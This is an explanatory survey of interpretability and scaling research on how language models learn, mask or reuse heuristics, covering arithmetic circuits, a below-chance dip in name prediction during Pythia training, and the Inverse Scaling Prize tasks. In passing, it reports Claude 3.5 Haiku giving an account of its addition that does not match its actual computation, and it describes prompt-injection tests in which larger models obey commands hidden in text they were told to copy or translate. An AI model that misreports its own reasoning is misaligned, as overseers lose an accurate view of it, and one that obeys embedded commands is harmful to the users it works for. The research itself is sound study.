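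Neurons with regular, wave-like weights carried the general method, and the rest stored the wrong answers. When the researchers deleted the irregular neurons, the network stopped giving the wrong answers but still solved new sums. Deleting the wave-like neurons had the opposite effect.

Doshi and colleagues then compared ways of making a network ignore the wrong answers. Weight decay turned nearly all the memorising neurons into general ones. The network began giving the true answers even to training sums whose answers had been replaced with wrong ones, so its training accuracy dropped to about 65%. *BatchNorm*, a component that rescales each neuron's output by a learned amount, could also make a network ignore the wrong answers, but it only turned down the memorising neurons' output. Although the two networks behave alike, BatchNorm masked the memory that weight decay removed.

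Liu and Lu's *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that memorisation masked the general method in networks trained on sums, up to 80% of which had wrong answers. At 80%, the networks answered new sums poorly, but keeping only the strongest wave in each neuron's weights recovered near-perfect accuracy. Dividing the neurons into a memorising group and a generalising group worked less well, because single neurons often did both. Doshi and colleagues did find a clean split between the groups. The results may differ because the two studies used different kinds of neuron.

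Liu and Lu also found that once a network was large enough to fit all its training answers, including the wrong ones, making it wider tended to improve its accuracy on new sums. These wider networks still retained everything they had memorised, so improvement with size is not evidence that memorised answers have been removed.

Together, the experiments suggest that a model removes an old method only if a better one can answer the training examples without it. The better method can't do that if some of the training answers are wrong, or if it relies on parts of the old method, as BERT's did. Training must also penalise the model for keeping mechanisms it doesn't need, and there must be enough data for the better method to incur a smaller penalty than the old one. Training then has to continue long after the model stops making errors on the training examples, and fine-tuning may be too short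 for that.

Size matters much less for how soon this happens. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks in 384 configurations and fitted the time before they generalised to

T ∝ H^(−0.27) D^(−2.04) η^(−0.50) λ^(−0.64)

where H is the network's width, D the amount of data, η the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. Doubling the data made generalisation arrive about four times as fast, while doubling the width made it arrive only about 1.2 times as fast.

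### The bag of heuristics

Large language models learn arithmetic from sums scattered through ordinary text, alongside many other things. Varma and colleagues doubt that grokking's sudden change would be typical in this setting. Grokking depends on there being only two methods, one learned quickly but inefficient and the other learned slowly but efficient, whereas a realistic task usually offers many partial methods in between.

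*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found partial methods in a study of four models that had not been fine-tuned on arithmetic, including the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position. Neurons in the later feed-forward layers then raise the logits of plausible answers. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on each operation.

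Most of these neurons follow simple rules. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of all the numbers in that range. Others respond, for example, when the first number is even or when the answer leaves a particular remainder when divided by a given number. Each rule favours many wrong answers too, but more rules favour the right answer, 158, than any other number. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of rules a *bag of heuristics*, and they matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one rule.

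Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums that rule applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The loss was only partial because other rules still supported the answer. Disabling neurons from several rules that applied to the same sum lowered accuracy far more.

In a comparison of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, slightly more neurons applied to the sums the model got wrong, although the researchers had expected it to fail when too few rules applied. Together, these neurons gave the right answer a little less support than for the sums it got right. No single faulty rule explains such an error, so there may be no particular heuristic to remove.

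Longer training did not replace the bag of heuristics with a better method. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, from the point where it became good at arithmetic (23,000 training steps) to the end of training (143,000). The neurons in the final bag appeared gradually, and at each stage they already accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution. Some early rules fell out of use, but others of the same kind replaced them. Disabling 25 heuristic neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so the model does not seem to have had a separate method to use instead.

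### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, adds numbers. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the model, used it to find likely steps in the computation, and tested those steps by changing the original model's internal states.

To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other found the last digit using something like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two gave 95.

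This method gives the exact answer as long as the rough estimate is close enough. If the estimate were 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be off by ten. Schoolbook addition can also be off by ten if someone forgets to carry, so the error alone would not show which method produced it.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But they found that it had used the same two paths to produce the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing it "in its head".

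The model also uses the single-digit table outside explicit sums. Lindsey and colleagues found that the part for 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced that part with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998.

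In another example, the model correctly completed "(4 + 5) * 3" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 pushed it towards answering 9, but they also supplied the 9 needed for the multiplication by 3. Other features, which detected that the expression had another step, favoured the second use. The model therefore reused the same features whose pull towards 9 was masked, so disabling them to remove that pull would also remove a step towards 27.

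These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small fraction of what the model does. The model could also be using a more exact method alongside the two paths. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) raises the possibility that heuristics and exact computation also coexist in one model when it compares quantities.

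### Larger models and models trained to reason

Nikankin and colleagues found similar heuristics in the versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, so scaling up did not replace them. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) reports that in each of three Llama models, with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, a shared core of heuristic neurons handled sums written in symbols, as Python code and as word problems.

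A model sometimes solved an arithmetic problem in one format and failed it in another. Naganna and colleagues copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful attempt into the failed one, which corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the model has one set of heuristics that it does not always activate properly. But these neurons are in the later layers, where the model forms its answer, so copying their activity may just have copied the answer. The original error could have occurred earlier, for instance if the model picked the wrong numbers out of a word problem.

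The closest evidence on reasoning comes from *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026), which tested successive versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on addition with two, four or six digits. The developers of this open model released copies from each stage of its later training. The first version had learned from example answers, the second also from preferences between answers, and the third also from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

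Probes could decode the carried digits from the internal states of the first and third versions about equally well, but the written reasoning had changed more. Dalton gave each version's reasoning to the other versions and asked them for the final answer. All three did about equally well when given the same reasoning, and all did better with the third version's. The last stage of training had therefore improved the model's written steps more than its ability to use them.

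When Dalton stopped the third version from attending to its statements about carrying, its later predictions changed more than when he blocked comparable random statements. So a model that writes out the schoolbook method before answering can actually use it, whereas Claude described that method only after finding the answer another way.

This looks like bypassing the rules of thumb, but the evidence is limited. On problems that the third version finished both with and without reasoning, reasoning raised its accuracy by 6.2 percentage points, not significantly more than the first version's gain. The third version also often failed to finish six-digit sums. Dalton's attempts to alter the internal carries did not reliably change the answers as expected, so the model may not use the carry information that the probes detected. Because he looked for carries and not for neurons that respond to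 ranges or remainders, later training could have changed the bag of heuristics without his probes detecting it.

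## The repeated name: a dip in accuracy early in language-model training

The heuristics that language models use for arithmetic build up gradually and support one another, so it is hard to say when one corrects another. In a simpler task, researchers can watch a heuristic form and then its correction. Given the opening "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary" next. A model that only copies names from earlier in the text is likely to favour "John", which appears twice. Copying names usually works, since a person mentioned once tends to come up again, but it fails here because John is unlikely to be giving the drink to himself.

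Researchers call this task *indirect object identification*. Their test sentences use many different names, but they usually compare only the logits of the two names in each sentence, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The logit difference is positive when the right name has the higher logit.

### How a trained model finds Mary

GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, gives the right name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3% of such sentences. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced most of this ability to 26 attention heads. Some detect, at the second "John", that the name has appeared before. *S-inhibition heads* (the S stands for "subject") carry this information to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. There, *name-mover heads* copy whichever name they attend to into the output,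 and the S-inhibition heads steer their attention away from "John".

The right answer therefore depends on the steering. Wang and colleagues disrupted it by adding a sentence that repeated Mary's name too, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part about John's gift. GPT-2 small then ranked John above Mary in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

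*Suppression heads* act on the output more directly. They attend to earlier words that the model is already about to predict and lower those words' scores. In GPT-2 small, they lower Mary's score, which slightly harms performance. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that these heads attended about equally to both names after the researchers replaced the input coming from the name movers. The suppression heads were therefore reacting to a prediction that other heads had already made.

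Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found much the same method in Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released 154 saved copies of each model. Both names already have high scores, and suppression heads help by lowering the score of the name that appears more often. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the method stayed the same from when it formed until the end of training. Tigges and colleagues also reported that once a model began to learn a task, its performance generally did not fall.

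### Below chance

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, looked more closely at the start of training. Pythia models begin with an accuracy near 50%, as expected of a network that has learned nothing. Accuracy then falls to 31.7% in the 160-million-parameter model, 29.3% at 410 million and 36.3% at 1 billion, before climbing to nearly 100%. The lowest point comes after 1,000 or 2,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

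The dip in accuracy does not show up in the loss, the usual measure of progress. The 160-million-parameter model's loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text fell at every check from step 1,000 to step 10,000, going from 3.73 to 2.68.

The dip also appears in other training runs and on other sentences. Accuracy fell below chance in each of nine other runs at the same model size, which used different random seeds, starting parameters or orderings of the data, and averaged 27.7%. With new names and sentence patterns, accuracy was 34.2%. On 34 varied sentences that Dahiya and Blondin wrote by hand, the smallest model's accuracy was 2.9%.

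But these figures only compare two names, and the model would rarely have written either. When its accuracy was lowest, the smallest model gave the repeated name a probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%. In 98.7% of sentences, the word it rated most likely to come next was neither name.

### The heads that copy John

To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of each attention head in turn and selected the heads whose replacement shifted the model toward the right name. In the smallest model, these were 21 of the 144 heads. They then replaced each selected head's output at the end of the sentence with its average over sentences in which no name repeats. On new names and sentence patterns, this raised the logit difference by 0.80 in the smallest model, 0.29 in the 410-million-parameter model, and 0.38 in the 1-billion-parameter model.

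The average preference for the wrong name had been 0.75, 0.70 and 0.54 on the main test sentences. The selected heads could therefore explain the whole error in the smallest model but only part of it in the other two. In the smallest model, 200 other sets of heads with similar attention and output changed the difference by at most 0.06. In a separately trained model of the same size, the best of the 200 did almost as well as the selected set.

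A further test showed that the heads copy a particular name. Dahiya and Blondin kept the sentence the same but replaced what these heads read at the first "John" with information from a sentence that had the other name there. The heads then supported that name instead.

The model still registered during the dip that the name had appeared before. *Detection Without Suppression*, an earlier version of the study, reports that a probe could detect the repetition with 99% accuracy at that point. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a probe reached about 89% on an untrained network. The signal the probe read did not cause the error, since removing it from the smallest model lowered accuracy further, to as little as 23%.

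### The suppressing head develops later

Dahiya and Blondin next searched the finished models for the single head that did most to favour the right name, and traced it back through training. In the 160-million-parameter model, it is head 9 in layer 8:

| Training step | Attention to the second "John" | Direct contribution to John's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1% | −0.02 |
| 2,000 (lowest accuracy) | 0.9% | −0.03 |
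| 3,000 | 84.9% | −1.34 |
| 5,000 | 69.2% | −4.59 |
| 143,000 | 93.4% | −6.22 |

The head was almost inactive when the model was most often wrong, and became active as accuracy recovered. To test whether it caused the recovery, Dahiya and Blondin copied its final parameters into the early model and changed nothing else:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Logit difference before | After | End of training | Share of the gap closed |
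|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 31.7% | 68.7% | −0.75 | +0.85 | +3.79 | 35% |
| 410M | 29.3% | 89.3% | −0.70 | +1.88 | +3.09 | 68% |
| 1B | 36.3% | 81.0% | −0.54 | +0.98 | +3.23 | 41% |

This intervention produced masking, because the copying heads kept the early model's parameters but the model now usually favored the right name. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads closed at most 11% of the gap, so the benefit depends on which heads are transplanted. The early head was not simply a weak version of the later one, since multiplying its output by 16 raised the smallest model's accuracy only to 36.3%. In the 410-million-parameter model, adding eight mature heads that promote the right name increased the share of the gap closed to 88%.

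### The second "John"

The effect of the name's second mention reverses during training. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the smallest model's internal state at that position with the state from a sentence that had another name there, such as "Alice". At the low point, this raised the logit difference by 0.95, from −0.75 to +0.20. In the finished model, it lowered the difference by 4.12, from +3.79 to −0.33. Replacing the state with random numbers of the same overall magnitude had almost identical effects, so the result comes from destroying the information at that position and hardly depends on the replacement name.

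A likely explanation is that the second "John" at first only adds support for John, and later also provides the evidence that the name is a repeat, which the suppressing head uses. The first "John" never changed this way. Disrupting it raised the logit difference by 2.15 at the low point and by 2.08 at the end of training, so it still supported the wrong answer in the finished model.

### Whether the copying survives

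If training had only masked the copying heads, replacing their output should still help the finished model, because the suppressing head would have less to outweigh. Dahiya and Blondin repeated the replacement later in training. The benefit shrank and became inconsistent, and in the released 160-million-parameter model the same heads eventually started to favour the right name. The separately trained model developed differently.

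The change from harmful to helpful suggests that the heads were reused, and their later roles offer some support for this. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists the roles that Tigges and colleagues assigned to heads in the finished 160-million-parameter model. Two of the 21 early copying heads are listed as name movers and a third as an S-inhibition head. Only seven heads on the list have either role, and about one of them would be among the 21 by chance, so the overlap is suggestive but small.

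Another of the 21, head 6 in layer 4, was among those that most strongly favoured John at the low point. Tigges and colleagues found that it acquired name-mover behaviour after about 4 billion tokens of training, roughly when accuracy was lowest, and abruptly lost it at 30 billion. The copying did disappear from that head, but other heads took it over.

Such turnover seems to be common. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) studied the heads that match verbs to their subjects in Pythia models, and no model had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training. Following a fixed set of heads can therefore show what happens to those heads, but not whether the model as a whole is still biased towards the repeated name.

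Disabling the correction in a finished model is a better test of that. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of the suppressing head alone, the logit difference fell by 1.6 to 2.7. But accuracy was still 78%, 90% and 99% in the three models, so the correction does not depend on one head.

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) disabled two groups of heads in the 1-billion-parameter model, one that attended mainly to the right name and one that attended mainly to the repeated name. The logit difference fell from +4.00 to −0.47, close to its value at the low point early in training. This slight preference for the repeated name suggests that other parts of the finished model still favour it, because the difference should have been near zero if the model had merely lost track of the answer.

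The early heuristic is therefore partly reused and partly masked. The finished model still needs to copy names to produce "Mary", and some of the early copying heads probably help. It also still leans towards the repeated name, but the correction normally outweighs this bias. The evidence for reuse is weaker than in BERT, where disabling three early heads nearly eliminated the better method.

Copying heads remain essential in much larger models. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) reports that removing 205 name-copying heads from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 cut its accuracy at copying names from 99% to 5%, while removing random heads had no such effect. The experiment did not test whether the larger model is also biased towards repeated names.

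### Other dips during training

Dahiya and Blondin found the same dip in Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, where accuracy fell to 32.3% and 42.0%. OLMo-1B, an open model from a different family, had an accuracy of 43.7% early in training and later reached 100%.

Some other tasks show a similar pattern. In one, the model reads the capitals of two countries and must repeat the first. Accuracy fell from 56.7% at step 512 to 8.3% at step 3,000, then rose to 91.7% by the end of training. An attention head that later suppressed the competing answer had almost no effect during the dip. Subject-verb agreement showed no comparable dip.

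*A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024) found that, in models trained on Chinese text, accuracy on many grammatical constructions dipped and recovered at around 100 million tokens. Accuracy does not always recover, however. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), a small model's score on an entity-tracking test fluctuated between 20% and 40% and never settled.

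A common rule with rarer exceptions may be enough to cause a dip. Dahiya and Blondin trained tiny networks on sequences of three symbols. The right answer was usually the last symbol, but it was the middle one when the last symbol repeated the first. All ten networks fell below chance on the exceptions.

Whether accuracy dips also depends on how common the exceptions are. Larger networks were trained on ordinary text mixed with sentences like the one about Mary and John. When those sentences made up 5% or 15% of the examples, accuracy dipped slightly below 50% and then rose to about 90%. At 30% there was no dip, much as Sabatelli's networks showed almost none when exceptions were common.

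None of this explains why Pythia models learn to copy before they learn to suppress. Dahiya and Blondin suggest that suppression may become useful only once copying has given the wrong name a substantial probability, or that the order may come from the training data. The first idea fits how suppression heads respond to predictions that other heads have already made.

### How far this resembles "goed"

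Like a child who says "went", then "goed", then "went" again, the model develops a pattern that usually works before it develops what restrains that pattern. Both get worse at a particular kind of case while improving overall.

But Pythia models have no equivalent of the early "went". Their accuracy starts near 50% because they are guessing, so the dip is not a loss of anything they had learned. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, offer a possible reason for the difference. They found that GPT-2 small learned patterns shared by classes of verbs no later than the habits of individual verbs. It distinguished verbs like "give" from verbs like "go" about 50 training steps before it distinguished the verbs within each class. A child's first "went" is knowledge of a single word, and a learner that starts with broad patterns would have little such knowledge to lose. This is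 only a tendency, since Haga and colleagues' small models did prefer "had" and "made" for a while before they overregularized them.

The corrections differ too. A child has to learn each irregular verb separately, but the Pythia models' correction also works for names and sentence patterns outside the main test, so a single change during training fixes the error for many names at once.

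## The Inverse Scaling Prize tasks

The Pythia models got worse and then better at one task during training. Accuracy can also fall as models get larger, which researchers call *inverse scaling*. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks where this happens. The paper counts a model as larger if its training used more computation, because it had more parameters, was trained on more text, or both.

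The organizers tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Some of the models were private, so entrants couldn't pick questions that exploited the quirks of every model. Of 99 entries, 11 won a third prize of $5,000. None won the larger prizes, mainly because the entries didn't show convincingly that failure would matter in the real world. The tasks are easy for people, who agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time.

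| Proposed cause | Task | What the model should do | Tempting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prior | Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, mistakes included | Correct the mistake |
| Strong prior | Memo Trap | End a famous quotation with a different word | Recite the original |
| Strong prior | Redefine | Use a new definition, such as π = 462 | Use the ordinary meaning |
| Strong prior | Prompt Injection | Copy or capitalise a sentence that contains a command | Obey the command |
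| Unwanted imitation | Modus Tollens | Accept "if P then Q; not Q; therefore not P" | Reject it, as people often do |
| Distractor task | Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | Continue the pattern |
| Distractor task | NeQA | Answer a question containing "not" | Ignore the "not" |
| Distractor task | Sig Figs | Round to significant figures | Round to decimal places |
| Distractor task | Into the Unknown | Pick the fact that would help answer a question | Pick a fact that repeats what the prompt says |
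| Misleading examples | Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds | Judge it by its outcome |
| Misleading examples | Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation | Copy the answer to the previous one |

McKenzie and colleagues proposed the four causes after studying the winning tasks. With a strong prior, a model follows what it memorized in training over the instructions in the prompt. In unwanted imitation, a model reproduces errors that are common in human writing. A *distractor task* is an easier task that resembles the real one but has a different answer. Misleading examples are correctly solved problems in the prompt that also fit a wrong rule.

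### A quotation and a bet

One Memo Trap prompt asks for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and then gives the opening words, "Absence makes the heart grow". The model is right if it gives "heavy" a higher probability than "fonder". A small model that has barely memorized the saying has little basis for favoring either word. A larger model has memorized it well, and the memory can outweigh the instruction. In most model families, accuracy fell steadily as size increased, and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model.

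Training this heuristic away completely would be a mistake, because a model that had forgotten the saying would pass the test but fail anyone who wanted the real quotation. As with the "-ed" rule, the best outcome is for the model to remember the saying but follow any instruction to depart from it.

In Hindsight Neglect, the prompt contains ten solved examples. In one, Michael has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of winning $5. He plays and loses $900, and the right answer is that he made a bad decision. In all ten examples, people win money on good bets and lose money on bad ones. The final question breaks the pattern. David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he wins. His average result would be

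0.94 × (−50) + 0.06 × 5 = −$46.70

so the bet was a bad one, although it paid off. Two rules fit the ten examples equally well, as position and shape did in the pictures of stars and moons. A model has to notice the examples' pattern before it can be misled by it, and the smallest models answered more or less at random. Larger ones fell well below chance. But OpenAI reported that GPT-4 got every question right, after accuracy had fallen across three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

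### Recovery at 540 billion parameters

*Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested PaLM, a family of Google models, on the 11 tasks. The largest model had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. The paper reported that only four tasks still showed inverse scaling: Pattern Match Suppression, Into the Unknown, Redefine and Prompt Injection. Accuracy on Repetitive Algebra rose throughout, and the other six tasks followed a U-shaped curve. The table gives accuracy in percent for every task except Prompt Injection, which was scored differently. The last two columns show the largest model's accuracy when the prompt also included a solved example, first without and then with its reasoning.

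| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | 540B, example | 540B, example with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | 98.3 | 98.4 |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | 65.9 | 82.5 |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | 65.3 | 71.4 |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | 78.4 | 99.9 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 52.2 |
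| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | 61.7 | 89.0 |
| Sig Figs | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | 72.8 | 43.1 |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 47.5 | 83.4 |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | 86.7 | 97.1 |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | 79.3 | 64.5 |

Some of these results are U-shaped only in a loose sense. On four of the six tasks, the largest model still did worse than the smallest. McKenzie and colleagues made this point about Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA, and it also holds for Modus Tollens. The largest model did much better than the smallest only on Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect.

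The left side of each curve is also hard to interpret. The 1-billion-parameter model was trained on 40 billion tokens and the others on 780 billion, so the first increase in model size is also a large increase in training. In Modus Tollens, every right answer is "yes", so the smallest model could have scored 100% without following any of the arguments. The drop to 0% at 8 billion parameters may mean only that the larger model was more likely to answer "no".

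### The distractor-task account

Wei and colleagues suggested that the U arises because every task in the contest contains a distractor task alongside the real one. Small models can do neither, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor task, so they confidently give the wrong answer. Large models can do the real task and ignore the distractor. Wei and colleagues called this explanation speculative. McKenzie and colleagues thought it fitted the distractor tasks and the misleading examples, but found it harder to say what would happen on tasks involving strong priors and unwanted imitation.

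An ability that a model needs for one task can act as a distractor in another. McKenzie and colleagues also tested copies of Anthropic's models saved during training. At around 1 billion tokens, accuracy on Pattern Match Suppression dropped sharply in all but the smallest model, where it dropped later. Accuracy on Resisting Correction jumped in most of the models at about the same time. A new ability to copy earlier text would explain both changes, since Resisting Correction requires copying, which is the wrong response in Pattern Match Suppression. The Pythia models' tendency to copy the repeated name also peaked within their first few billion tokens.

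### How two improving skills make a U

The best evidence for the account comes from NeQA, because Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) measured the two skills separately in *Beyond Positive Scaling*. They took ordinary questions with two possible answers and added a negation, which swaps the right and wrong answers. For example, "Child wants?" becomes "Child does not want?", with "love" and "marriage" as the choices. A model must know the answer to the original question and notice the "not".

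Suppose a model answers a fraction q of the original questions correctly and takes account of the "not" with probability s. It gets a negated question right if it does both, or if it does neither and the two errors cancel out. Its accuracy is therefore

t = qs + (1 − q)(1 − s)

A small model that guesses has q = 0.5, so t = 0.5. A medium-sized model that knows more but always misses the "not" might have q = 0.8 and s = 0, which gives t = 0.2. If a large model has q = 0.9 and s = 0.9, then t = 0.82. Neither skill ever got worse, but accuracy fell from 50% to 20% and then rose to 82%. Rearranging the formula shows why:

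t − ½ = 2(q − ½)(s − ½)

Knowing more answers lowers accuracy when s is below one half and raises it when s is above one half. Accuracy follows a U shape because q grows steadily, while s stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly.

Zhang and colleagues found roughly this pattern in a series of GPT-3 models that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. They measured s by asking whether a sentence and its negation were the same or different. Guessing gives 50% on that test, so s is twice the amount by which a model's score exceeds 50%. The fourth column here comes from putting their scores into the formula:

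| Model | Original questions | Same or different | NeQA, from the formula | NeQA, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada (smallest) | 41% | 63% | 54% | 61% |
| babbage | 47% | 49% | 53% | 53% |
| curie | 51% | 50% | 49% | 48% |
| davinci (largest) | 88% | 51% | 14% | 31% |
| davinci, version 2 | 94% | 95% | 85% | 56% |
| davinci, version 3 | 95% | 99% | 93% | 71% |

The formula gets the shape of the trend right but exaggerates both the fall and the recovery. Zhang and colleagues meant it to explain the trend, not predict exact scores. The recovery also came between versions of davinci, so it may be due more to further training than to size. In the original GPT-3 series, accuracy fell from 54% to 33% and never recovered.

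Training data matters too. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models of different sizes on statements about whether a text was good or bad, a few of which contained "not". When these negated statements made up 0.01% of the examples, larger models did worse on them. At 0.1%, performance followed a U-shaped curve as model size increased, and at 1%, larger models did better. Training on the examples three times instead of once had a similar effect to adding more negated ones. Dahiya and Blondin also found that the dip over training disappeared when exceptions were common enough.

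### Is the distractor gone?

The U-shaped curve doesn't show whether a larger model has lost its tendency to do the distractor task or only masks it. Wei and colleagues pointed out that testing a model on the distractor task alone wouldn't show this either, because the distractor task and the true task could compete and also help each other.

In NeQA, the heuristic of answering the original question probably both helps the model and misleads it. The third version of davinci was better at the original questions than any smaller model, and it needed those answers to reverse them. This looks like reuse, much as BERT needed its word-matching heads to compare two sentences. But the version that could answer 95% of the original questions, and could tell a sentence from its negation 99% of the time, got only 71% of the negated questions right. It had both skills but often failed to combine them,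 as we would expect if it still tended to give the original answer. However, the test of telling a sentence from its negation was easier because it showed the two sentences side by side.

Changing the prompt gives clearer evidence, because it can mask a heuristic but not remove it. The largest PaLM model answered 40.0% of the NeQA questions correctly by default and 89.0% when the prompt included an example with reasoning. On Memo Trap, the same change raised accuracy from 40.2% to 82.5%. The new prompts masked the heuristic, at least on the questions where the answer changed.

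The example's reasoning can make the reuse explicit. Zhang and colleagues' version shows the model how to answer the question without the "not" and then pick the other option. With such prompts, GPT-3's accuracy on NeQA rose with size, reaching 65% in the largest model.

This help is less reliable than these cases suggest. Adding reasoning to the example raised the largest PaLM model's accuracy on eight of the ten tasks, but lowered it by about 30 percentage points on Sig Figs and about 15 on Repetitive Algebra. The choice of example also matters. On Pattern Match Suppression, Wei and colleagues found that a randomly chosen example raised accuracy to 24.4%, while one fixed example left it at 0.2%. Adding "Let's think step by step" without an example rarely helped, and on Memo Trap it cut accuracy to 0.3%. On tasks where it lowered accuracy, the models often wrote no reasoning.

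### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, without needing an example. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested three such models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, on nine of the original tasks. All three scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. More reasoning mostly helped or made no difference. The main exception was Memo Trap, where Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with reasoning than without it. The best current models are far more capable than these 2025 models.

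Gema and colleagues then designed new tasks on which longer reasoning lowered accuracy. In one, the model had to count the fruits when you have an apple and an orange, but the prompt also included irrelevant statements about probability. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it answered immediately. When the researchers asked for more and more reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%. Its written reasoning often included the simple answer but then returned to the irrelevant numbers.

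They also sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five irrelevant statements in the prompt, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. This doesn't show that length caused the errors, since whatever leads a model to a wrong answer may also make it write more. When they controlled the length by asking for more reasoning, R1's accuracy did not fall.

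Another set of questions imitates famous puzzles. One states the chance that two people in a room share a birthday and then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but models often recognised the birthday paradox and started working through its complicated solution. Adding irrelevant statements made o3 more accurate, probably because they made the puzzle harder to recognise. As in Memo Trap, a strong prior causes the error, but here the model recalls a method instead of a phrase.

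In a third task, models predict students' grades from their habits. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on hours of study, the best predictor, but with longer reasoning it gave more weight to sleep and stress. Giving it solved examples largely corrected this.

In these cases, reasoning brings out a heuristic that a quick answer suppresses. The models can still count to two, much as children who insisted on the centre of a block could still balance it by feel. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that, in models that answer questions about sound, training that rewarded the reasoning process made longer reasoning help instead of hurt.

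### Inverse scaling in 2026

McKenzie and colleagues expected the Prompt Injection task to stay difficult. Performance first improved with size, as models learned to copy the sentence they were given, and then got worse as they became better at following commands. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline with stray remarks not meant as attacks. They gave models a task, such as translation, to perform on a document containing three leftover notes like "Output as JSON". A model passed only if it did the task, kept the right format and ignored all three notes.

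In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) passed 66.0% of the tests without reasoning, while the largest (235 billion) passed 37.6%. Reasoning before answering lowered the pass rate in the models that use all their parameters for every token, which have up to 32 billion parameters. It raised the pass rate in three models, including the largest, that use only some of their parameters for each token. The effects of size and design are hard to separate here.

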